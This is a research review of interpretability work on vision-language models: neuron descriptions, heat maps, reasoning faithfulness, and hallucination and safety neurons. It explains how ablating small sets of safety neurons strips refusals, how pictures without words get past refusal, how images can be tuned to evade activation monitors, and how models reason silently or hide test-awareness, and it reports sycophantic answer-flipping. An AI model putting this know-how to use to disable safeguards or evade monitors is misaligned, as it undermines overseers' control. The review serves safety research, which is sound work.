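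CLIP's errors were partly due to how the researchers used it. It chooses the best match from a list of labels, and a list with "apple" and "iPod" has no option for an apple with a note stuck to it. Better-worded labels reduce the error considerably. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that OpenAI considered the weakness peculiar to CLIP, a result of training on pictures and text together. Developers also train today's VLMs on both, and although these models can write a full sentence about what they detect, text in the picture can still mislead them. In the surgical study by Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, a false caption about bleeding, which is closer to a written label than to an instruction, was enough to lower accuracy.

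CLIP could also recognise things without having a dedicated neuron for them. It could often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and no obvious combination of neurons that served the same purpose. So even a correct description of every neuron would have left out some of what the model could do.

### From a picture to a word

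Two later studies traced what neurons contribute to the output. In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues connected an image encoder to a language model that had learned only from text, training only a linear projection between them. According to *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), they found that the translation from image to text happened after the early layers. Neurons deeper in the language model responded to particular visual concepts, and intervening on them changed the captions. The language model had apparently acquired these neurons from text, but they also worked on images.

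Lee and colleagues, by contrast, used a Jacobian lens and found the concept "dog" at the picture's patches early in the model. The two studies used different models and tools, so they don't strictly conflict, but the stage at which a picture becomes words seems to depend on both the model and the tool.

Xu and colleagues later found neurons in LLaVA that respond to both images and text, including one that responds to pictures of doughnuts and to the word "doughnuts". They counted a photograph as activating a neuron if the neuron's activation exceeded 2, on a scale from 0 to 10, on more than four image patches. They counted the accompanying text if activation exceeded 3 on more than two tokens. Different thresholds would give different numbers of "visual", "text" and "multimodal" neurons, so the categories are partly a matter of convention.

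A neuron in CLIP can affect the output directly or through later attention heads. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found that the indirect effect was more informative. For any given neuron, it was significant for fewer than 2% of images. They could approximate this effect by a single direction in the space where CLIP compares pictures with text, which let them describe it in words.

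Those descriptions often combined unrelated things, such as ships and cars. The researchers used the combinations to produce misleading pictures in bulk. If two concepts share neurons, adding one of them to a scene can push CLIP towards the other. The pictures contain objects that look somewhat out of place, but no hidden noise. Neurons that mix concepts are therefore a possible weakness as well as an inconvenience for researchers, at least in CLIP.

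### Why neurons seemed to mix concepts

A neuron that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Because of cases like this, Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Four neurons could represent four concepts with one neuron each, but six if each concept used a different pair. Each neuron would then respond to three concepts. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, since otherwise the active pairs overlap and it becomes unclear which concepts are present.

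Large layers have far more room for such combinations. In a layer of 11,008 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1% (1/√11,008), so the layer could represent many more than 11,008 concepts with little interference. Anyone examining a single neuron would then find that it responds to a mix of unrelated concepts.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the jumble. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations a, computes the activations f of a much larger set of new units, and tries to rebuild the original list from them:

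f = ReLU(E · a + b)

â = D · f + c

training minimises: |a − â|² + λ × Σf

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the tables E and D and the constants b and c. The first term of the last line penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most of the new units stay at zero for any given input, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. If the method works, cats and cars get separate units. Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet in 2024. According to a summary in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a commentary on that work, the resulting units responded to the same concept across languages and across text and images.

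However, researchers end up explaining a second network that only approximates the first. Anything the reconstruction drops is missing from every explanation based on it. This matters for a security review because an attacker could use what is missing.

A more basic problem is that the method can give plausible results where there is nothing to explain. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" related to emotion, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper reviews evidence that sparse autoencoders, probes, heat maps and even some causal analyses can produce convincing explanations of networks whose weights are random. A random network has learned nothing, but its inputs have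 structure, and some of that structure remains in the network's activations, so a unit might respond to lamps because lamps look alike.

They recommend testing every explanation against an explicit alternative. For the lamp neuron, a researcher could run the same procedure on an untrained copy of LLaVA. If "lamps" and similar descriptions scored nearly as well on that copy, a high score would be weak evidence that the trained model had learned anything about lamps.

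### The case that neurons are already clean

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata challenged the older view of neurons, which he had helped to establish. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked on the CLIP study and the early research behind superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the original examples, and that the late layers of Inception v1 looked incoherent because of ordinary faults in its design and weak tools for examining it. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

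Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that appear to mix concepts started with one concept and expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

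An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the question have all changed since, and some of the jump from 1.7% to 90% must come from a change in what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

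Other groups had reached similar conclusions with different methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in January that tracing a computation through neurons takes no more units than tracing it through a sparse autoencoder. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neuron descriptions in another Qwen model more strictly than by correlation. They switched a neuron off, measured how much worse the model's predictions became, then replaced the missing activations with ones simulated from the description alone. This reversed 73% of the damage that they estimated the best possible simulation could reverse.

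That is a better test than the lamp neuron's score, because it combines prediction with ablation. But it applies to strong activations, where the descriptions work best. A judge given a description could also predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) focused mainly on what a neuron adds to the model's output, while most earlier work had looked at what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts.

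This result is less reassuring for security than it sounds. One neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B pushes the output towards "John" when the text is about either the author of the fourth Gospel or a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The neuron has one effect on the output but two unrelated triggers, and an attacker controls the inputs. CLIP's finance neuron could similarly count as having a single meaning, since piggy banks and dollar signs both relate to money, but adding dollar signs to a photo of a dog still made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

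*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes whether clean neurons would make a model easy to understand. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%, the level Tigges and colleagues had found tolerable. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but the number needed still rises. In the Gemma 3 family, it rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

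This was the group's first post there. It doesn't test the 90% estimate, which they plan to do next, but it does point to a practical difficulty. Gemma 3 represents a picture as 256 tokens. If each needed as many neurons as a token of text does, a full account of how the largest model processed one photograph would involve about 73 million activations, even if each neuron were simple.

Cammarata's essay draws its evidence from image classifiers and language models, and Shone and Dunlap's study draws its evidence from language models, so neither settles the matter for VLMs. A VLM joins the two kinds of network, which gives some reason to expect its neurons to be equally clean, but the effect of joining them is uncertain. Schwettmann and colleagues showed that neurons formed on text can acquire a role when the model processes images, and a description written from passages of text might miss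 that role.

### Descriptions that leave something out

The "John" neuron already had an automated description, of the kind much earlier work relied on, but that description does not mention John. It covered when the neuron activates but not what it contributes. A monitor that searched such descriptions for neurons related to a name would have missed this one.

Goh and colleagues found that 18% of the CLIP neurons they sampled responded to several distinct things. A one-line description would have been incomplete for most of those neurons. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work showing that descriptions also change with the examples used, so two teams could describe the same neuron differently and both be right about their own data.

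How much an omission matters depends on who relies on the description. A researcher who wants a rough idea of how LLaVA represents lamps can accept a description that leaves out a neuron's stray response to windows. But if a model checks whether a stove is off, and bright reflections in a window activate the same neuron as a flame, the person certifying the model needs the description to include those reflections. An attacker will look for the inputs that the description omits.

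### Heat maps that do not track causes

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an answer. One common method calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the answer's probability. Another displays how much attention each patch receives. Users like heat maps because they are quick to compare with the picture.

Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods on image classifiers in 2018 by replacing the trained weights with random ones. This should completely change any map that explains the model, but some maps barely changed, apparently because those methods mostly trace edges in the picture. Such a map can outline the cat under the kitchen table without depending on anything the model has learned about cats.

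Attention in VLMs has a different weakness, since it can be on the right object when the answer is wrong. When Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the relevant part of the picture, most of the errors remained, even where a probe had found the right information. In those cases, a map of the adjusted attention would have shown a user the correct object highlighted, despite the wrong answer.

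The blurred pictures in CounterCount support the same conclusion. When only the rabbit's ears, for example, were in focus, an accurate heat map would have highlighted them, yet the models counted only slightly better than they did with the full picture. Neither study set out to evaluate heat maps, but both show that the location of the evidence is a poor indicator of whether the model used it.

Heat maps are more useful when the error comes from the model relying on the wrong part of the image. If lettering in a picture of a meerkat leads the model to label it "iPod", a reasonable map would probably highlight the lettering, and a reviewer would understand the problem at once. Heat maps are least useful when the error comes from the language prior, because the prior doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

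### Written reasoning

Asadi and colleagues' missing-image tests provide the clearest measured cases of unfaithful reasoning in VLMs. When an image is provided, researchers have to introduce a known cause by adding a cue that changes the answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested models with misleading cues in text and in pictures. The models rarely acknowledged subtle cues in a picture, but acknowledged explicit cues in the text more often. Models trained specifically to reason had the same weakness. Some responses reasoned their way to the correct answer and then abruptly gave a different one, an inconsistency that a careful reader could notice.

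Written reasoning is sometimes faithful, as in the oncology study by Clusmann and colleagues, where some models' outputs revealed the injected instruction. But an explicit instruction is easier to report than a learned association, such as that between chairs and four legs, which may never appear in the model's reasoning.

The problem may be getting worse, because a model that can work out more of a problem silently needs to write down less of its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

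### How far developers trust their own tools

This is one reason Anthropic wants tools that read activations directly. The team's long-term aim was a full account of a model's mechanisms, but in December 2026 Lindsey announced that it now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

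Anthropic's most promising tools translate activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from those words. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

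They needed the confirmation because training rewards only the reconstruction and doesn't explicitly require the description to be faithful, or even readable. A description could help reconstruct the activation and still include a false detail.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but Lindsey thinks they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Tests of individual neurons support this view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, they need no labels, which would help with a threat nobody has collected examples of yet.

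Those detection tests used text. A monitor meant to catch altered photographs would need its own test, with an attacker who knows about the monitor. Someone with a copy of the model's weights can adjust a picture until the model gives the wrong answer. The same procedure can also use the monitor's output and keep adjusting the picture until the monitor no longer raises an alarm.

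## Experiments that change neurons to test the link with harmful outputs

A monitor that reads activations can help prevent harm only if those activations are related to the harmful output. Researchers test this by changing neurons and seeing how the model's behavior changes. They have found small groups of neurons that strongly affect whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The evidence that these neurons also affect hallucination is much weaker, and most of it comes from text questions.

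### What an intervention can show

A neuron that is active when a model describes a missing microwave may cause the error or only accompany it, which is why researchers use ablation. But switching off almost any group of neurons disturbs a network, so they also switch off an equal number of random neurons, preferably in the same layers, and subtract the result:

specific effect = change with the chosen neurons off − change with random neurons off

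These experiments also need to test the model's general ability. A model that can only produce gibberish will neither refuse requests nor describe objects that aren't in the image, so refusals and hallucinations would both fall because the model was broken.

It can also be misleading when nothing changes, because other neurons sometimes take over from the ones that are off. Researchers call this self-repair.

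### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons behind false answers to general-knowledge questions. They asked language models each question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, which excluded lucky guesses and occasional slips. They then measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was producing the words that contained the answer:

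contribution = size of the neuron's part of the layer's output / size of the layer's whole output

A classifier learned to predict from these contributions whether an answer was false. Its training included a penalty that favours using few neurons:

training minimises: prediction error + λ × Σ|weight|

Most of the weights fell to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight, so that a larger contribution predicted a false answer, are the "H-Neurons". They made up between one in 100,000 and about one in 2,900 of a model's neurons.

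The table shows how often the classifier was right on new trivia questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with an invented name. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia: H-Neurons | Trivia: random | Invented things: H-Neurons | Invented things: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
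| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

H-Neurons predicted whether answers were false more accurately than random neurons in every comparison except the one on invented things with Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the trivia answers were false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Random neurons were also more accurate than guessing, which suggests that many neurons carry some information about whether an answer is false.

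Prediction alone doesn't show that the neurons affect a model's output, so the researchers next multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured four kinds of what they call over-compliance, where a model goes along with a user at the expense of truth or safety. They tested whether the models would answer a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers, accept false information in the prompt, abandon a right answer when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", or answer a harmful request that came with a jailbreak.

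All four behaviours generally became more common as the factor rose. The three smaller models changed somewhat more than the three larger ones. Some results went up and down. For example, Gemma 3 4B first became more likely to abandon correct answers and then less likely.

Gao and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a kind of compliance, because the user expects an answer and the model supplies one. This would fit the missing-image tests, in which models diagnosed X-rays that were not attached. It would also mean that harmful error and harmful compliance share a cause.

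The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The researchers used random neurons as a control for prediction but report no such control for the change in behaviour. Tripling the activation of other neurons might also have weakened refusals. In addition, one of the four tests faults the model for basing its answer on a document in the prompt that contradicts its training data, though users who paste in a document usually want an answer based on it.

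They also tested when the neurons arise. Classifiers trained on the finished models still worked on the base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The later training also changed H-Neurons less than most other neurons. H-Neurons therefore seem to form before the model learns to refuse. If they do encourage harmful compliance, they probably reflect a tendency that refusal training has to overcome, rather than being part of the refusal mechanism.

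### Whether these neurons exist as described

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated much of this work on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, and confirmed that a few neurons can predict false answers. They scored the classifier by the probability that it rates a random false answer as more likely to be false than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Using at most nine of Gemma's 348,160 neurons, the classifier scored 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

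They also tested whether the search finds the same neurons each time. The penalty in the classifier's training gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 1. It can put all the weight on one neuron or divide it equally:

all on one neuron: |1| + |0| = 1

divided equally: |0.5| + |0.5| = 1

The penalty is the same, so a small chance variation in the data can decide which neuron gets the label. If the penalty used squared weights, dividing the weight would give a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and would be the better choice.

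The results fit this explanation. Of 22 H-Neurons in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set. When Cavus and colleagues switched to the squared penalty, at most a quarter of the H-Neurons remained among the top-ranked neurons. They also repeated the search on resampled data and measured the overlap between the resulting sets:

overlap = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set

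The average was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the questions. Two sets of ten neurons that share six would score 0.43. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question.

An H-Neuron is therefore better understood as one of a larger group of neurons that carry similar information. This makes little difference for detecting false answers, but a developer who removed only the labelled neurons might leave most of the group in place.

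Finally, they switched the neurons off and measured how many questions the models answered correctly.

| Model and questions | Normal | H-Neurons off | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Accuracy fell slightly when these neurons were turned off, although one might expect it to rise if they caused hallucination. The scoring could have hidden an improvement, because it counted explicit refusals to answer as wrong. A model that replaced invented answers with refusals would therefore not have scored higher.

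Cavus and colleagues regard the fall as evidence that the neurons have a causal effect because it was statistically significant. But their significance test compared the altered model with the normal one, not with the model in which random neurons were changed. Changing random neurons moved accuracy by 1.4 points in one model and 1.8 in the other, so any effect specific to the chosen neurons is small. They didn't test general ability, which they call the most important next step. They also didn't test harmful requests, so Gao and colleagues' link between hallucination and harmful compliance still needs confirmation.

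Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, also found that classifiers in five open models scored 0.783 on the subject they were trained on but only 0.563 on other subjects. Cavus and colleagues' classifiers transferred better between sets of questions, scoring from 0.626 to 0.868. This may be because their questions all asked for facts, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi included moral reasoning and flaws in computer code. A neuron that predicts false trivia answers may therefore do little to help predict false descriptions of pictures.

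### Attempts with pictures

Gemma 3 accepts pictures, but Gao and Cavus and their colleagues gave it only text. Other researchers have looked for the causes of visual hallucination in VLMs, often by activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher could run a model on a picture of a kitchen where it wrongly reports a microwave and on a picture where it answers correctly, then copy activations between the runs until the answer changes.

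*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this technique to five VLMs with different designs, using POPE's hardest questions, and finds a similar arrangement of two pathways in all five. Suppressing the pathway associated with hallucination reduced invented objects by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026) attributes hallucination mainly to neurons for particular visual concepts, which are disrupted or become active when they shouldn't. Neurons that are active for every picture had little influence.

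Unlike over-compliance, this second explanation places the fault in how the model represents the picture. If a microwave neuron is active for a kitchen that has no microwave, there is no obvious reason why that would affect a request for a poison recipe. Both explanations could be right about different errors, since a model could misread a picture and also tend to answer when it should say that it can't tell.

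Some researchers change attention instead of neurons. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) treats attention to the picture and attention to the text as separate causes and alters each in turn. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) argues that removing whole attention heads is often too crude to locate a cause, so it intervenes on separate routes within each head.

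### Where refusal sits

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten open VLMs for safety neurons, meaning neurons whose ablation makes a model refuse harmful requests less often. They searched once with harmful text requests and again with harmful pictures. Each picture came with the same neutral question, so the harmful content was only in the picture.

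A neuron counted only if its effect on refusals stood out from those of 300 control neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons they had found and repeated the search to find backup neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 text safety neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found between 38% and 78% of the total, so a single search could have missed more than half.

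The table shows how refusal rates changed, in percentage points, when they switched off all the neurons of one kind.

| | Text safety neurons | Visual safety neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per model | 48 to 130 | 0 to 9 |
| Requests like those in the search | −9 to −33 | −2.8 to −40 |
| Requests from other collections | −2 to −21 | −6.3 to +3.7 |
| Harmful request in text (average) | −43 | +0.6 |
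| Harmful picture, neutral question (average) | −20 | +5 |

The text safety neurons made up about 0.01% of each model's neurons or less, and switching them off reduced refusals even for requests from other collections. The few visual safety neurons had a large effect for pictures like those used to find them, but almost none for other pictures. More than four fifths of the harmful pictures came from one collection, so these neurons may respond to features of that collection rather than to danger in general.

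Two models had no visual safety neurons. This means little for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which refused only 5.7% of the time when the search began. The result for Gemma-4-31B is more interesting because the model refused more than 90% of the time, yet no single neuron passed the test.

Ablating text safety neurons affected some models much more than others. For harmful requests in text, refusals fell from 93% to 6% in Qwen3-VL-2B but only from 98% to 90% in Qwen3.5-9B. In some models, ablation reduced stock phrases such as "I cannot" more than it reduced refusals, so counting those phrases would overstate the effect. On one set of requests, Gemma-4-31B's use of such phrases fell by 23.5 percentage points, but its refusals fell by only 2 points according to GPT-4o's ratings of the full responses.

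### Whether refusal neurons also affect errors

The same experiments partly test whether refusal and hallucination depend on the same neurons. If they did, switching off the text safety neurons should have changed how accurately the models answered harmless questions. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. Scores on MMMU, which uses pictures, changed by at most 1.1 points in five models.

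This suggests that a VLM can lose many of its refusals without getting worse at reading pictures, but MMMU was a poor test of this. The models scored only about 20% to 31% before the ablation, so some may have been close to guessing. Asadi and colleagues' missing-image tests also showed that models can answer many questions of this type without the picture. Running POPE or CounterCount before and after the ablation would be more informative.

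Researchers could also run the reverse experiment by finding both H-Neurons and safety neurons in one model, then measuring false answers and refusals after changing each group. The two groups should have opposite effects on refusals, since amplifying H-Neurons and switching off safety neurons both made models more compliant. Gao and colleagues found H-Neurons in different models from the ten in which Li, Zhang and colleagues found safety neurons, so nobody can yet compare the two sets of neurons. This kind of evidence therefore gives little support to the theory that hallucinations and jailbreaks share a structure.

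### Five directions against fifty

Information can be spread over many neurons, so Li, Zhang and colleagues also looked for the directions (particular combinations of activations) that best separate harmful from harmless inputs. They removed these directions from the model's activations and counted refusal phrases. From the results, they conclude that about 5 directions capture text safety, while visual safety needs at least 50.

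Their most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each number is the change in the refusal rate in percentage points.

| Directions removed | Text | Random directions, text | Pictures | Random directions, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

For pictures, removing 5 directions lowers refusals by 33 points, and removing 50 lowers them by 53. But removing 50 random directions also lowers refusals by 25 points. After subtracting the drop from random directions, the effect is 25 points for one direction, 22 for 5 and 28 for 50. This correction is rough because the two effects may not simply add up, but it leaves little evidence that visual safety in this model depends on as many as 50 directions.

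Removing five directions lowered refusals on text requests by only 5 points, whereas switching off this model's 105 text safety neurons lowered them by 72 points on harmful text requests. The two experiments used different requests and ways of counting, but the five directions clearly don't contain everything that makes the model refuse. The effect of removing directions stops growing at five.

Results from other models support the contrast better. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the effect for pictures grew from 7 to 42 points as the number of directions rose from 5 to 50, while the effect for text grew only from 7 to 9. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, 5 text directions lowered refusals by 48 points, and 50 lowered them by 52. But the researchers report results for random directions only for Qwen2.5-VL, so some of the growth in the other models may come from general disturbance.

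### Pictures that get past refusal

The neuron results fit how the ten models behaved before anyone changed their neurons. When the text request was harmful, five of them refused more than 90% of the time, whichever picture came with it. When the question was neutral and only the picture showed something harmful, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93%. Rates rose to between 62% and 100% when the picture contained the harmful request in writing. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 58% of the time for harmful scenes and 89% for written requests.

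Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on text, and that a picture triggers it to the extent that the model can extract words from the picture. This is plausible because developers have trained refusals largely on written requests. A dangerous scene without any writing could then fail to trigger a refusal, even if a sentence describing the same danger would trigger one. Some of the difference may arise simply because a picture can show a dangerous purpose less clearly than a sentence states it.

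They also found that the models rarely refused a harmless question that came with an unrelated harmful picture. This is less worrying, because a model can reasonably help with a spreadsheet formula even if the user attaches a photograph of a weapon.

When a picture gets past a model's refusal, the model may have misread it, for instance by describing a weapon as a kitchen tool, and helped because it missed the danger. The model may also describe the scene correctly but fail to treat it as dangerous, which involves no hallucination. Researchers could measure how often misreading leads to harmful compliance by asking the models to describe each picture and comparing refusal rates for correct and incorrect descriptions.

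### Neurons shared by text, pictures and sound

Two other studies give a different account of visual safety. In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept text, pictures and audio. They identified safety neurons for each kind of input and kept those that appeared in all three groups. They propose that these shared neurons are the core of a model's safety, whatever form a request takes.

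Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, compared requests in ten languages, some dangerous mainly because of the picture and others mainly because of the text. Within a language, the two kinds of request shared 70 to 80% of their safety neurons.

Both groups switched off the neurons they had found and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that produce an unsafe answer.

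| Model and test | Normal | Safety neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, all input types | 29.1% | 45.2% | 30.4% |
| VITA-1.5, all input types | 27.7% | 46.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, danger in the picture | 30.7% | 51.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, danger in the text | 19.6% | 58.4% | 20.7% |

The first two rows come from Yu and colleagues and the others from Shi and colleagues. In every row, changing the safety neurons had a much larger effect than changing random ones. General ability barely changed. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.0% on a test of text, pictures and sound before its neurons were changed and 48.2% afterward. Neither group repeated its search to look for backup neurons, so there may be more safety neurons than they found.

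Yu and colleagues also amplified the shared neurons, which had the opposite effect. For harmful requests with text and pictures, the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 51.2% to 12.2%. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose only from 41.3% to 42.0%, so the model had not started refusing everything.

Different languages shared fewer safety neurons than pictures and text did. Related languages such as French, Spanish and German had 55 to 60% of their safety neurons in common, while Chinese shared 30 to 40% with the European languages. Languages with more safety neurons also tended to have lower attack success rates, with a correlation of −0.81 when the harmful content was in the picture. In the unmodified model, these picture-based attacks succeeded 14% of the time in English and 45% in Russian. The correlation doesn't show that having more safety neurons makes a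 language safer, because it covers only ten languages and no experiment varied the number of neurons. More training data in a language could explain both its larger number of safety neurons and its lower attack success rate.

### Why the studies disagree

Two of the studies used Qwen3-VL-8B, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement. In this model, Li, Zhang and colleagues found 92 text safety neurons and only three visual ones. Switching off the three visual neurons made the model refuse harmful pictures slightly more often. Shi and colleagues found that most of the neurons for dangerous pictures were also neurons for dangerous text, and that switching off safety neurons made picture attacks much more successful.

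The way the teams searched probably explains part of this.

| | Li, Zhang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to refuse during the search | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test of effect on refusals | One neuron at a time, then together | Together | Together |
| Repeated search for backups | Yes | No | No |

While searching, Yu and colleagues added a written instruction to each harmful request, telling the model that the request was unsafe and that it should refuse. They did not add this instruction to the harmless requests. Since the same words accompanied harmful text, pictures and audio, any neuron that responds to those words could turn up in all three groups. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the instruction. Shi and colleagues used a similar instruction.

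Yu and colleagues argue that jailbreaks often prevent a model from refusing, so without an instruction the refusal neurons might not be active enough to find. They also argue that adding it to the harmless requests would have activated the same neurons and spoiled the comparison. That is a good reason to use an instruction, but a neutral instruction of similar length on the harmless requests would have been a useful control. Still, the instruction doesn't explain why ablating the safety neurons had far more effect than ablating random ones.

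The test pictures in *SafeNexus* combined generated scenes with written keywords, and the audio was computer-generated speech. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that written words in a picture can strongly trigger refusals, so a model might use the same neurons for all these inputs because each contains words. Their search relied mostly on photographs, which makes it a better test of whether a model recognises danger without written words.

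The groups also used different standards for counting a neuron. Li, Zhang and colleagues required each neuron to have a measurable effect by itself. The other two groups selected neurons by their activity and tested them together, so they could include many neurons whose individual effects are tiny. If visual safety depends on small contributions from many neurons, the first method would find almost none of them, while the second would find a large group with a combined effect. This would explain why Gemma-4-31B refused most harmful pictures although no single neuron seemed responsible.

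The studies' results also agree more than their conclusions suggest. When Li, Zhang and colleagues switched off the text safety neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B, its refusals of harmful pictures paired with a neutral question fell by 14.5 points. All three teams therefore found that neurons which help a model refuse dangerous text also help it refuse dangerous pictures. They disagree mainly about how much of visual safety these neurons account for.

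The papers by Yu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues share three authors and use nearly the same method, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent confirmations. A better check would be to repeat the search on Qwen3-VL-8B without the instruction, using photographs that contain no writing, and count how many of the 92 text safety neurons it finds. Other teams would have to locate those neurons themselves, because Li, Zhang and colleagues decided not to publish a list that attackers could use.

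### Opacity as a cause and as an obstacle

Refusals fell in these experiments because researchers changed particular neurons, and they would have fallen just as far if every neuron had a correct description. The experiments therefore do not suggest that unexplained neurons make a model comply with harmful requests. Models are vulnerable because many refusals depend on a small part of the network, which anyone who can download the weights can change. A better explanation of where that part is would help them do so.

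Opacity makes it harder to find out why a model failed. If Qwen3-VL-8B fails to refuse a dangerous photograph, its developers can choose between two explanations, both from researchers with full access to the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues' explanation would lead them to apply safety training directly to the model's representations of pictures, while Shi and colleagues' would lead them to strengthen the safety neurons they identified, most of which also serve for text. Developers have even less evidence to explain a false description of the same photograph, because the best-known hallucination neurons were identified using text questions and vary from one search to the next.

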